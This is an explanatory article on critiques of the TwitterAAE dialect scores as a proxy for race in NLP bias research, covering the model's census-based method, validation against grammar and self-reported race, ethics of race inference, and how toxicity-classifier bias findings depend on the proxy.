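# Critiques of TwitterAAE's dialect labels as a stand-in for race in NLP bias research

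## What do the TwitterAAE labels measure?

TwitterAAE is a collection of 59.2 million public tweets from 2013, together with a statistical model that scores text by how closely its words match the language of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods in the United States. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced it in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* to improve how natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that handles human language, deals with African-American English. Researchers soon began using the scores as a proxy for race, which Twitter accounts do not normally state, to test for bias, such as whether a hate-speech filter treats Black users worse than white users. Many of these studies split the scores into two classes and treated each class as the race of the people who wrote the tweets.

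African-American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL), is a rule-governed variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Its speakers can leave out a form of "to be" ("he woke", for "he is woke"), use *be* for habits ("he be driving"), mark a finished action with *done* ("I done lost my wallet") and mark the near future with *finna*. Online spelling often follows pronunciation, as in "den" for "then". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at over 30 million. Many Black Americans do not speak AAE, or speak it only in some settings, and some people who speak it are not Black.

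NLP tools learn mostly from mainstream written English, and Blodgett and her co-authors suspected that they would perform worse on AAE. A popular language identification program classified 13.2% of the AAE-like tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the tweets in white-aligned English, though nearly all of the rejected tweets in both groups were in English. Testing this at scale required a lot of AAE. Earlier researchers had used keyword searches, hip-hop lyrics or television subtitles, but a keyword search mainly returns the AAE that the searcher already had in mind. The team started from census data instead, which didn't require a word list.

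### From neighbourhoods to words

The TwitterAAE team started with an archive of 16 billion tweets. About 90 million had coordinates inside a US census block group, an area with typically 600 to 3,000 residents. To keep the text conversational, the team dropped retweets, tweets with links or at least three hashtags, and tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each tweet, the team looked up what share of the block group was non-Hispanic Black, non-Hispanic white, Hispanic and Asian, then averaged these shares over all of a user's tweets.

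The result is four numbers per user, which describe the areas the user tweets from. A user with the profile "30% Black" tweets from areas where, on average, 30% of residents are Black. Blodgett and colleagues note that treating this figure as the probability that the user is Black would require "strong assumptions", and they prefer to call it a rough proxy for the user's likely demographics and neighbourhood. *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text* (Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, 2018) lists four weaknesses even in that proxy: census figures go out of date, Twitter users differ from the general population, users who share their location differ from other Twitter users, and people tweet away from home.

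The next step uses a model with four "topics", one per census group. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in a vocabulary of 191,873. An early version had only two topics, Black and not Black, and Spanish words ended up in the Black topic. With four topics, they went into the "Asian" topic with other foreign languages, not the Hispanic one. The team therefore trusts only the African-American and white topics, and checked only those two against linguistic evidence.

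Each tweet gets its own mixture of the four topics. The mixture starts near the author's neighbourhood profile, and the tweet's words can shift it. This matters because one person may write AAE to friends and mainstream English to everyone else, and because many tweets from mostly Black neighbourhoods contain no AAE.

To fit the model, the team used Gibbs sampling, a procedure that goes through the corpus word by word and repeatedly reassigns each word to a topic at random, with probabilities that depend on the current assignments of all the others. For a word $w$ in message $m$ by user $u$, the probability of topic $k$ is

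$$p(z = k) \;\propto\; \frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \times \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}$$

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic. $N_{wk}$ counts how often the word is currently assigned to topic $k$ across the corpus, $N_k$ counts all words in the topic, and $\beta$ and the vocabulary size $V$ only keep rare words from getting a probability of zero. In the second fraction, which concerns the message, $N_{mk}$ counts the message's other words currently in topic $k$, $N_m$ counts all its other words, and $\pi_{uk}$ is the census share from the user's profile. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the neighbourhood. Blodgett and colleagues chose 10, which gives it the same weight as ten extra words.

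For example, a user's profile might be 30% Black, 60% white and 10% other, and seven words of an eight-word tweet might already be in the African-American topic. If the eighth word is equally likely under every topic, only the other words and the profile affect its assignment, and it joins the African-American topic with probability (7 + 3)/(7 + 10), or 0.59. If it were the only word in the tweet, the probability would be 3/10, the neighbourhood share. A single distinctive word can outweigh that share. If the word were 20 times as likely under the African-American topic as under any other, the probability would rise from 0.30 to about 0.90.

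The team made 300 passes over the corpus and averaged the results of the last 50. A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words that the model assigns to the African-American topic, which is also the model's probability that a word picked at random from the tweet came from that topic. A user's score is the average over all of the user's words.

A tweet can rank as strongly AAE-like without containing any AAE. If every word in a tweet is neutral and its author tweets from areas that are 90% Black, the expected score is the neighbourhood share, 0.9. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, acknowledge that a high score can come from the demographic starting point or from words peculiar to the African-American topic.

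### Why the correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence

Users' AAE scores correlate at about 0.8 with the Black share in their census profiles. This correlation doesn't independently validate the labels, because the census profile is an input to the model and $\alpha$ controls how closely the output follows it. Raising $\alpha$ raises the correlation, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, every tweet's mixture approaches its author's neighbourhood profile, whatever the tweet contains. Blodgett and colleagues set $\alpha$ by hand and call the choice inherently difficult, since race and AAE use are only imperfectly related.

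The African-American topic's correlation of 0.8 is evidence of little more than that it avoided the failure of the "Asian" topic, which reached only 0.29 under the same $\alpha$. The team could tell from that low correlation that the "Asian" topic had picked up something other than the language of Asian neighbourhoods.

The geographic premise, that AAE use on Twitter follows where African Americans live, has better support from outside the model. In slides on grammatical variation within AAE, Masis reports a correlation of 0.79 between a score for AAE grammar and the relative size of the African-American population. But a correlation across places doesn't show which residents wrote the tweets.

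### Scoring new text

Many later studies apply the model to text outside the collection, using slanglab's *twitteraae*, a small program from the corpus's makers. The program keeps the four word distributions but replaces the neighbourhood's census profile with a flat prior of 1/16 for each topic. Together, the four priors carry as much weight as a quarter of a word, whereas the census profile carried as much as ten words.

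In the earlier example, the neutral eighth word would now join the seven others in the African-American topic with probability (7 + 1/16)/(7 + 1/4), or 0.97, no matter where the author lived. Two short inputs in the program's documentation show the effect. "Hello there" scores 0.17 for the African-American topic and 0.33 for the white one, while "af af af", a vulgar online intensifier abbreviated and repeated three times, scores 0.84 for the African-American topic regardless of who types it. The makers also warn there that the outputs are "not confidence values about the probability of the author's demographics" and estimate only the proportion of words from each variety.

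Two different kinds of score are both called TwitterAAE labels. The scores that come with the 2013 tweets are based on words and location, while the scores for new text are based only on words. Neither uses the writers' self-reported race.

### The 80% cut-off

To compare NLP tools on two clearly separate sets of tweets, Blodgett and colleagues kept users who scored at least 80% on either the AAE topic or the white topic across all their tweets. They excluded anyone with 5% or more of their words in the Hispanic and Asian topics combined. This left 830,000 African-American-aligned tweets and 7.3 million white-aligned ones, together less than 14% of the collection. The cutoff removes most people who mix varieties, although the model was designed to accommodate them. It also gives the same label to users who scored 81% and 99% on a topic.

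Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) applied the 80% threshold, previously used for users, to single tweets. Sap, Card and colleagues did the same in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), an influential study of toxicity classifiers, and described the threshold as the recommended one. A user's score averages over everything the user wrote, but a single tweet may contain only a few words. Blodgett and O'Connor found that 41.7% of the African-American-aligned messages had five or fewer tokens (words, emojis and the like). At that length, in the original scores, the ten notional words from the neighbourhood outweigh the real ones by at least two to one.

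Blodgett and O'Connor hesitated to call the two sets "AAE" and "SAE" (Standard American English) corpora, because they are based on "simply demographically correlated language models". Later descriptions have often been less careful. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* says the corpus identifies tweets "from African American accounts" through geolocation and network analysis. The 2016 method included no network analysis and did not establish any account holder's race. Yet the same 2026 paper disclaims any use of dialect as a proxy for racial identity.

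### Checks against spelling and grammar

The scores still have some linguistic basis. Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation and compared each one's probability under the African-American topic with its probability under the rest of the model. The ratio was at least 1 for 30 of the spellings and at least 100 for 13 of them. It was about 1,800 for "sholl" (sure) and about 930 for "iont" (I don't). Only "brotha" had a ratio below 1, and it seems to have passed into general use.

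Grammar is a harder test because the model treats a tweet as a bag of words, ignoring their order. The team found that habitual *be* ("I be tripping") was about 12 times as frequent in the African-American-aligned set as in the white-aligned one, future *gone* or *gon* ("then she gon be") about 14 times, and completive *done* about 9 times. The test is not fully independent of the model, since spellings such as "gon" are in its vocabulary, but gaps this large would be hard to explain if the scores had missed AAE.

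The team also drew 200,000 tweets from each tenth of the score range. All three constructions became more common as the score rose to the 0.7–0.8 band, then less common above it. The team suggests that tweet length may explain the decline. Tweets averaged 9.4 tokens across the samples but only 8.6 and 7.1 in the two highest bands, which leaves less room for multiword constructions. Short, neutral tweets from heavily Black areas may also contribute, since their scores depend more on location than on language. A study that uses only tweets scoring above 0.8 as its AAE sample therefore leaves out the band where these constructions are most common.

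More recently, Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted seven grammatical features in a sample of about 110,000 TwitterAAE tweets and in 272 interviews with native AAE speakers. Habitual *be* appeared in 44.1 of every 10,000 sentences on Twitter and 29.7 in the interviews, and *done* in 13.5 and 11.4. Negative concord ("I don't never have no problems") was more common in the interviews, at 514.9 compared with 249.8 on Twitter. Tweets and long interviews differ in many ways, so an exact match was unlikely, but the tweets clearly contain AAE grammar, at rates of the same order of magnitude as in native speakers' speech. The features are still rare in absolute terms. Even the most frequent of the seven in the tweets, the missing "to be", occurs in only about 2.5% of sentences, so a typical AAE-labelled tweet gets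 its label from its vocabulary and spelling. Dunlap and McCoy caution that the labels mark text with elements of AAE and do not show that a native speaker wrote it.

### The check against self-reported race

Self-reported race is the relevant check for a study that treats the AAE score as race. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar surveyed 374 African-American and 3,182 white Twitter users about their race and collected their tweets. Sap and colleagues ran the AAE score on this data and report, in a footnote, a correlation of 0.21 with self-reported African-American race, which means the two share about 4% of their variance. Even in TwitterAAE itself, the score's correlation with the AAE group was only 0.61.

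The 0.21 correlation may be low partly because it appears to compare tweets one at a time, and because fewer than one participant in ten was African-American, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. The scores are much more informative when many tweets are pooled. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained models to reproduce the TwitterAAE message scores, applied them to each participant's tweets (about 1,300 per person on average) and averaged the results. These averages separated African-American participants from the others with an AUC of 0.802, meaning that a randomly chosen African-American participant ranked above a randomly chosen other participant about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A word-based model trained directly on the self-reports did better, at 0.866, with far less training data.

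The scores therefore carry information about race, but only a little in each tweet. Some of that information may come from topic rather than dialect. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar note that groups also differ in what they talk about, such as sports, and a model that learns from neighbourhoods and single words cannot distinguish dialect words from words about a favourite subject. They advise against using even their own, better models to judge individuals.

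### High scores on web pages

Outside Twitter, the tool's scores can reflect subject matter instead of dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the tool to look for AAE in C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. Three native AAE speakers with backgrounds in linguistics or computational linguistics then judged 1,054 of the texts. They agreed well on whether a text contained recognisable AAE features (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the score measured how much AAE a web text contains, the share of texts with AAE features should have risen with the score.

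| AAE score | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

It fell by almost half. Many of the documents without AAE were lists of search terms and artist names such as Lil Wayne. Such names resemble AAE vocabulary. The way the tool works also suggests that lists score high because they contain few common English words. These words fit every topic about equally, so they dilute the score of ordinary AAE prose, but a page of rappers' names, like "af af af", has hardly any.

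Texts with real AAE features were not always written by AAE speakers. In the standard version of C4, the annotators thought that 51% of the texts with such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not look like human writing, and others came from corporate social media accounts borrowing the style.

These percentages do not carry over directly to tweets. The model learned its word distributions from short conversational messages, and Deas and colleagues themselves caution that it may not generalise to other kinds of text. TwitterAAE had filtered out links, heavy hashtag use and popular accounts, the nearest things on Twitter to a page of search terms. AAE is also very rare in C4, where the tool picked out fewer than one document in a thousand, so even occasional false positives can outnumber the genuine cases. The top band holds just 120 documents.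 On tweets, the grammar counts also drop above 0.8, but from a high point that the score had correctly located. Having AAE speakers judge tweets from every score band would settle the matter. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* comes closest. Three native speakers rated how natural the AAE was in 2,000 examples from the corpus, and all three gave the same answer 87.0% of the time. That figure measures their agreement, but it doesn't show how many of the tweets they found natural or whether the number rises with the score.

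## Why do critics object to the proxy, and should race be inferred at all?

The TwitterAAE scores identify AAE reasonably well across many tweets but are a poor guide to any one writer's race. Critics object to the proxy on three grounds: dialect and race are different things, a two-class label misrepresents how people use AAE, and inferring strangers' race from their posts may be unethical even when the inference is accurate. Solving one problem doesn't solve the others, so a better dialect detector, for example, would not make it acceptable to guess people's race.

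### Dialect is not race

*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field et al., 2021) reviewed 79 papers on race from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP research. Nine used the TwitterAAE tweets or model, eleven used lists of names associated with Black or white Americans, and ten used explicit phrases such as "Black woman", often in template sentences. None of these sources records how anyone identifies racially. Field and colleagues credit TwitterAAE as the basis of most work on performance gaps in NLP, but add that it is "explicitly not intended to infer race". Su Lin Blodgett, first author of the 2016 TwitterAAE paper, co-wrote the survey.

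More broadly, critics object that most NLP researchers treat race as a fixed attribute with one correct value, usually a US census category. Social scientists distinguish several meanings of race, including racial identity (how a person identifies), observed race (what others take the person to be), and reflected race (what the person believes others see). A woman might identify as Black, be seen as Hispanic by a shop assistant, and believe that strangers think she is white. The census changed what it measured in 1960, when it began asking people to state their own race instead of relying on interviewers.

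Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that researchers should choose the meaning of race that fits the outcome they are studying. A poorly matched measure can misrepresent or understate a disparity. Self-identification suits research on voting, for instance, while observed race suits research on discrimination. They distinguish judgements of race based on appearance from those made after some interaction, when language, accent and surname can also influence the observer. They recommend the interaction-based kind for studying housing, employment and language discrimination.

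One defence of dialect labels is that a hate-speech filter that receives only a tweet's text can treat Black writers differently only through cues in that text, such as dialect. If the question is how the filter responds to AAE, dialect is the right variable, and a Black user's tweets in mainstream English belong in the comparison group. But the filter may also react to topics, names or mentions of race, which a dialect comparison can miss. A TwitterAAE score doesn't measure observed race either, since nobody asked readers what race they took the writer to be.

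Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also trained a model on tweets by 3,380 users whose race outside annotators had judged from their profiles and tweets. It separated African-American survey participants from the others with an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.866 for the model trained on self-reports and 0.802 for the one based on TwitterAAE scores. The comparison is rough because the TwitterAAE model was built differently, but it suggests that for African-American users, replacing self-identified race with dialect loses more information than replacing it with observed race.

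### Why renaming the label is not enough

Replacing "race" with "dialect" would not answer the criticism of NLP bias research in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), even though it would make researchers' claims match their measurements. *Language (Technology) is Power* reviewed 146 papers on bias in systems that process written text and compared each paper's reasons for concern with what it measured or tried to fix. Thirty papers cited allocational harms, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Far more of the techniques dealt with representational harms, such as stereotyping a group or failing to recognise that it exists. About a third of the papers gave no apparent ethical reason for concern, and often treated bias as a problem of system performance.

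Blodgett and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Researchers should draw on work outside NLP about language and social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as harmful in themselves.
- They should state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.
- They should study how people in affected communities use language, engage with their experiences, and question the power that technologists hold over them.

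A case study applies these recommendations to six papers on AAE. Two have Blodgett herself as first author: the 2016 paper that introduced TwitterAAE and a 2018 paper on parsing, the automatic analysis of grammar. Four of the six, including Blodgett's two, report only that NLP tools work less well on AAE. The other two, on toxicity detection, also explain that a biased filter can encourage negative views of AAE, remove its speakers' posts and push them to change how they write. The case study credits all six papers with exposing the limits of existing systems but faults them for ignoring research on AAE, racial hierarchies and beliefs that link language to race. It does not object to the TwitterAAE labels themselves, the census method or the 80% cut-off.

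Its central claim is that AAE "cannot be separated from its speakers", who are mainly Black Americans and face systemic racism. Schools penalise them for using AAE, they encounter discrimination when looking for housing, and courts misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. A filter that treats AAE as offensive adds to this discrimination. A researcher who describes the result only as a dialect effect leaves out much of why it matters.

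Dialect is not race, so a tweet's dialect can't settle whether its author is Black. This limit on measurement is compatible with the social claim that any explanation of why it is harmful for a system to penalise AAE has to include racism. A study can therefore label texts by dialect and explain the harm in terms of race without assigning a race to any writer. A study can also establish a performance gap without a theory of racial hierarchy, as the 2016 paper did, but the gap alone doesn't show who is harmed or how badly.

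### AAE is not a yes-or-no property

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, cite estimates that 80–90% of Black Americans speak AAE. But they may not use it in every message, since discrimination at work and in schools has given many of them reason to keep it for personal settings. When the team asked 104 Black Americans which variety a chatbot should use, they tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in casual ones. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also note that AAE use is associated with lower income and education. A sample of strongly AAE-like tweets may therefore not represent Black users of all classes.

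Johnson, Everson and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English*, treat AAE as a continuum. They measure the dialect density of a stretch of speech as

$$\text{density} = \frac{N_{ph} + N_{ms}}{N}$$

where $N_{ph}$ is the number of AAE pronunciation features, $N_{ms}$ is the number of grammatical ones and $N$ is the number of words. In writing, "I be out every Friday" has one grammatical feature, habitual *be*, in five words, which gives a density of 0.2.

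In interviews with AAE speakers from five places, average density ranged from 0.042 on the Lower East Side of Manhattan to 0.194 in Princeville, North Carolina. A yes-or-no label hides this variation, and a single density figure can miss differences in the kinds of features speakers use. Speakers in Washington, DC had about twice the overall density of those on the Lower East Side, but less than a fifth of the grammatical density (0.004 compared with 0.025). Different teams scored the interviews from the two places, so some of that contrast may come from the scoring.

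Most of the density in these interviews came from pronunciation, which tweets show only through spelling. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) adapted the measure to 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles. The researchers searched for features such as completive *done*, missing forms of "to be" and spellings like "iont", scaled each feature's score from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. They excluded tweets with five or fewer tokens as too short to score, a rule that would also have removed many of the African-American-aligned messages in TwitterAAE.

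Dorn and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between a tweet's dialect density and the share of Black residents in its neighbourhood. That is surprisingly high for single tweets, most of which contain few dialect features, and would be easier to explain if it were calculated from neighbourhood averages. Either way, the correlation doesn't establish any writer's race.

Scoring features separately lets researchers investigate which ones cause a system's errors. The Los Angeles study tested software that detects emotions in text. The software's judgements, like those of annotators who didn't speak AAE, were more closely tied to profanity-related features than those of African-American AAE speakers were. A single AAE label could not have shown this. For its main comparison, though, the team divided tweets into "high" and "low" density at a cutoff of 0.07. One popular model wrongly detected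 anger in 25% of the low-density tweets and 60% of the high-density ones. Part of that gap may come from how the team defined the groups, because the density measure counts some profanity as AAE, including the N-word.

Feature-level measures also depend on detecting the features reliably. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020), a study of Indian English, found that omissions, such as a missing preposition, were among the hardest to detect. This matters for AAE because omitting "to be" is one of its more common grammatical features.

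Large language models may be able to detect dialect features. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested two models on 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. The models had to detect five features: habitual *be*, missing "to be", missing third-person *-s* ("he come"), *is* or *was* with a plural subject, and multiple negation. The team compared the models' answers with a linguist's using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed features and false alarms.

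| System | Average F1 across the five features |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.84–0.91 |
| Earlier classifier trained on AAE interviews | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 0.62–0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62–0.65 |

The ranges reflect two ways of writing the instructions. The weaker systems' errors were mostly false alarms. When they reported a missing third-person *-s* under the standard instructions, they were wrong nearly four times out of five. An audit that used such a detector would count a lot of mainstream English as AAE. The two language models date from April 2025, so newer ones may do better. The answer key came from one linguist, and no AAE speaker checked it.

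The excerpts are also evidence against binary labels. De Timmerman and colleagues chose interviews in which an African-American interviewer had a close relationship with the speaker, because people often shift towards mainstream English with strangers. Even so, 37 of the 100 excerpts contained none of the five features. So the absence of these features from a short text is weak evidence that its author doesn't speak AAE.

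Binary labels are still useful for testing whether a system treats clear examples of AAE and mainstream English differently at all. But the size of any gap applies only to the extremes that the 80% cut-off keeps. Graded scores can show whether errors increase steadily with dialect density or appear only at the top of the range.

### Should anyone infer race from posts?

In her keynote *What I Won't Build* (2020), Rachael Tatman, a linguist who works on conversational AI, said she refuses to help build "social category detectors", which she defined as systems that try to infer a user's social category without the user volunteering it. Her examples included Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's race predictor and a 2017 paper on political affiliation that she had co-written. For Tatman, whether to build a system matters more than whether it is equally accurate for every group. On her definition, using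 TwitterAAE to assign a race to users would count as building such a detector, but using it only to score the dialect of a text probably would not.

A more accurate detector is still dangerous because it is more useful for surveillance or harassment. Errors also cause harm by imposing an identity on someone. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) examines similar problems with inferring demographic traits from names, including misgendering and racialisation (assigning people to racial categories). Three of its authors are trans and have names that popular inference tools probably cannot interpret.

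Research meant to reduce bias still needs the consent of the people it profiles. Field and colleagues cite a 2019 dataset for which IBM researchers annotated a million Flickr photos with facial measurements, skin colour, age and gender to make facial recognition fairer. The Flickr users had not explicitly agreed to this, and some sued, claiming that IBM had exposed them to surveillance and identity theft. Field and colleagues warn that NLP researchers could repeat the mistake by profiling social media users to make their datasets more diverse.

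X, formerly Twitter, also restricts the practice. In *Restricted use cases*, it forbids developers to "derive or infer" a user's racial or ethnic origin, or to store such an inference. It also bans individual profiling and the use of its data for surveillance. It permits aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs, if the analysis complies with the law and X's other terms. A file listing an inferred race beside each username would conflict with the ban on inferring race. A table of a filter's error rates on AAE and mainstream English fits the exception for aggregate analysis more easily, if the researchers keep no identifiers and infer nobody's race.

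The main reply to these objections is that measuring a disparity between groups requires some information about who belongs to them. Critics largely accept this. Tatman tells developers to test their systems on the groups whose language is likely to differ, and Hanna and colleagues support reporting results by group if researchers justify the categories. Hanna and colleagues are more wary of replacing race with "race-like" categories that an algorithm has found in data, because people will still interpret these as race. They were responding to a proposal to derive categories from patterns of segregation, but TwitterAAE illustrates the problem well, since later researchers read its topics as race despite its makers' warnings.

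### Asking people about their race

Asking people to report their own race avoids much of the problem. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar recruited Twitter users in the United States through an online survey and paid them $3 per study. Participants chose their race or ethnicity from census-style options and gave a Twitter handle with more than 100 tweets. The researchers excluded 22 people who later admitted giving a false handle, and 10 handles that belonged to celebrities. They also left 153 multiracial participants and 40 who had chosen "Other" out of the analysis because these groups were small and varied. Even self-reported data can end up as a few exclusive categories.

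Surveys are expensive, and people willing to share their handles may differ from those who refuse. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, instead looked for people who had stated their race in their Twitter profiles. They searched a 1% sample of Twitter from 2011 to 2019 for words such as "black", "white", "asian" and "latina", and found 2.5 million users who matched exactly one group. Many of these matches were not self-reports, since "black" might describe a sheep or a coffee. The team filtered out other colour words, plurals such as "white people", common phrases and quotations, and scored whether the surrounding words suggested a self-description. A stricter method accepted only pairs such as "Black woman" or "Asian guy".

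| | Survey | Profile statements |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar | Wood-Doughty and colleagues |
| Users in the four main groups | 3,937 | 31,000 to 135,000, depending on the filter |
| Share who are Black | 9.5% | 25% to 46% |
| Main source of bias | People willing to join and share a handle | People who mention race in a profile |
| Main source of error | False answers | Profiles that software misreads |
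| Consent | Participants agreed to take part | Researchers used public profiles without asking |
| Access | Registered academics only | Researchers with ethics approval and a signed agreement |

The survey is the better test of an audit's labels, because participants answered a direct question about race. The profile data offer far more examples for training a classifier, but training on them brings back the inference that Tatman opposes. Wood-Doughty and colleagues defend inferring race, arguing that research in areas such as public health needs demographic information. They accept that someone could misuse their models to track or harass minorities, and their agreement allows only population-level analysis, not predictions about individuals.

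Restricting research to aggregates protects individuals better, but it doesn't make the labels accurate. On a test set with equal numbers from the four groups, one of the team's best models correctly identified about two-thirds of the Black users. Only 62% of the users it labelled Black were Black, as were 11% of those it labelled otherwise. Suppose that a filter wrongly removes posts by 20% of Black users and 10% of everyone else. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the filter's errors, an audit with these labels would find

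$$(0.62 - 0.11) \times (20 - 10) \approx 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

instead of the true 10. Collecting more users would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Dialect-based labels can also lead an audit to overstate the gap between Black and white users as a whole, even when it correctly measures the penalty on AAE. If the filter reacts to AAE, the labels identify the Black users whose posts the filter is most likely to remove and miss those whom it treats most like white users.

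## How much do findings of racial bias in toxicity detection depend on the proxy?

Toxicity classifiers look considerably more biased when researchers group tweets by AAE score than by users' self-reported race. Sap and colleagues made both comparisons with the same two classifiers in 2019. Large language models have since largely replaced small neural networks like these, so the results don't describe current filters.

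Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on about 25,000 tweets that Thomas Davidson's team released in 2017 (the Davidson dataset), which crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They trained the other on about 100,000 tweets that Antigoni-Maria Founta's team released in 2018 (the Founta dataset), labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none. They then ran both classifiers on TwitterAAE tweets that passed the 80% cut-off, and on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race.

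| Training data and class | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio | Black authors | White authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset, offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% | 2.1 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
| Founta dataset, abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% | 2.2 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.5 |

The percentages are the average probability that the classifier assigned to the class, which is not quite the share of tweets it would flag. The abstract gives a single figure for both comparisons, "up to two times more likely" to be labelled offensive, although the ratio for Black authors was only 1.5. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) repeats the single figure for both groups.

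### A dialect penalty and a gap between groups

Grouping tweets by dialect estimates how a classifier treats strongly marked AAE, while grouping them by the user's race estimates how much more often it flags one group's tweets than another's, across everything they post. Since many Black users' tweets contain little or no AAE, a large gap between dialects can produce a much smaller gap between racial groups.

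Suppose that a filter flags 40% of strongly AAE tweets and 15% of all others, and that nothing else about the author matters. If strongly AAE tweets are 20% of Black users' posts and 2% of white users' posts, the filter flags

$$0.20 \times 40 + 0.80 \times 15 = 20\%$$

of Black users' posts and

$$0.02 \times 40 + 0.98 \times 15 = 15.5\%$$

of white users' posts. The dialect ratio is 2.7 and the group ratio is 1.3, and both are correct. The group average also hides who bears the cost. A Black user who writes almost entirely in AAE faces nearly the full penalty, while one who tweets in mainstream English faces none.

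In this simple model, the group gap is the dialect gap multiplied by the difference in how often the two groups write strongly marked AAE (25 × 0.18 = 4.5 percentage points). For strongly marked dialect to explain all of the race gap that Sap and colleagues found, the groups' rates of writing it would have to differ by about 32 percentage points for the first classifier and 26 for the second. Those differences seem large, given that AAE scores correlated with self-reported race at only 0.21 in the survey tweets. Milder AAE, topics or swearing probably contributed as well.

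This calculation is rough because the two comparisons used different tweets. The first classifier gave white-aligned tweets in TwitterAAE an average of 18.5% but tweets by white survey participants 13.5%, so some of the difference between the results may come from the different tweets rather than the proxy. A cleaner test would score the survey participants' tweets for AAE and calculate both gaps on the same tweets.

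### Five datasets and two keywords

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used only the dialect proxy but covered more training datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets: the two that Sap and colleagues used, two from Zeerak Waseem (one made with Dirk Hovy) and one from Jennifer Golbeck's team. They then compared how the classifiers labeled 1.1 million tweets by users whose AAE scores averaged at least 80% and 14.5 million by users who met the same threshold for white-aligned English. They called the two sets "black-aligned" and "white-aligned", and acknowledged that some tweets may not have been written by members of the corresponding racial group.

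A classifier might flag more AAE tweets simply because they contain more of the words it treats as abusive. The N-word spelled with a final *-a* appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "b\*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets with one of these words. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the classifier assigned the class to black-aligned tweets more often.

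| Training dataset | Class | All tweets | Tweets with the N-word | Tweets with "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta, 2018 | Hate | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
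| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Most gaps shrank, and a few reversed slightly. The gap grew in one case, with the Founta classifier labelling 7.4% of black-aligned tweets containing "b\*tch" as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the bias tends to persist even when tweets share a keyword.

In the keyword comparison, the Davidson and Founta classifiers each put about 99% or more of the tweets with either keyword into one of their two negative classes, in both groups. A filter that removed all of those tweets would therefore have treated the two groups almost identically. The severity of the labels did vary. The Davidson classifier labeled 64.5% of white-aligned tweets with the N-word as hate speech, compared with 57.8% of black-aligned ones, and labeled nearly all the rest as offensive.

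Holding a word constant also removes part of what an audit may want to measure. If AAE speakers often use a word harmlessly, a filter that flags it burdens them more than other speakers, even if it treats each occurrence the same way. The full comparison includes that burden, while the keyword comparison tests whether the surrounding language adds to it.

### Words that count twice

Davidson and colleagues also caution that, in their own results, the same words may raise both a tweet's toxicity score and its AAE score. TwitterAAE's model learned which words are typical of Black neighbourhoods, and some of them are swear words or slurs. Selecting tweets with high AAE scores therefore favours tweets containing words that also raise toxicity scores, so part of the gap comes from how the sample was selected.

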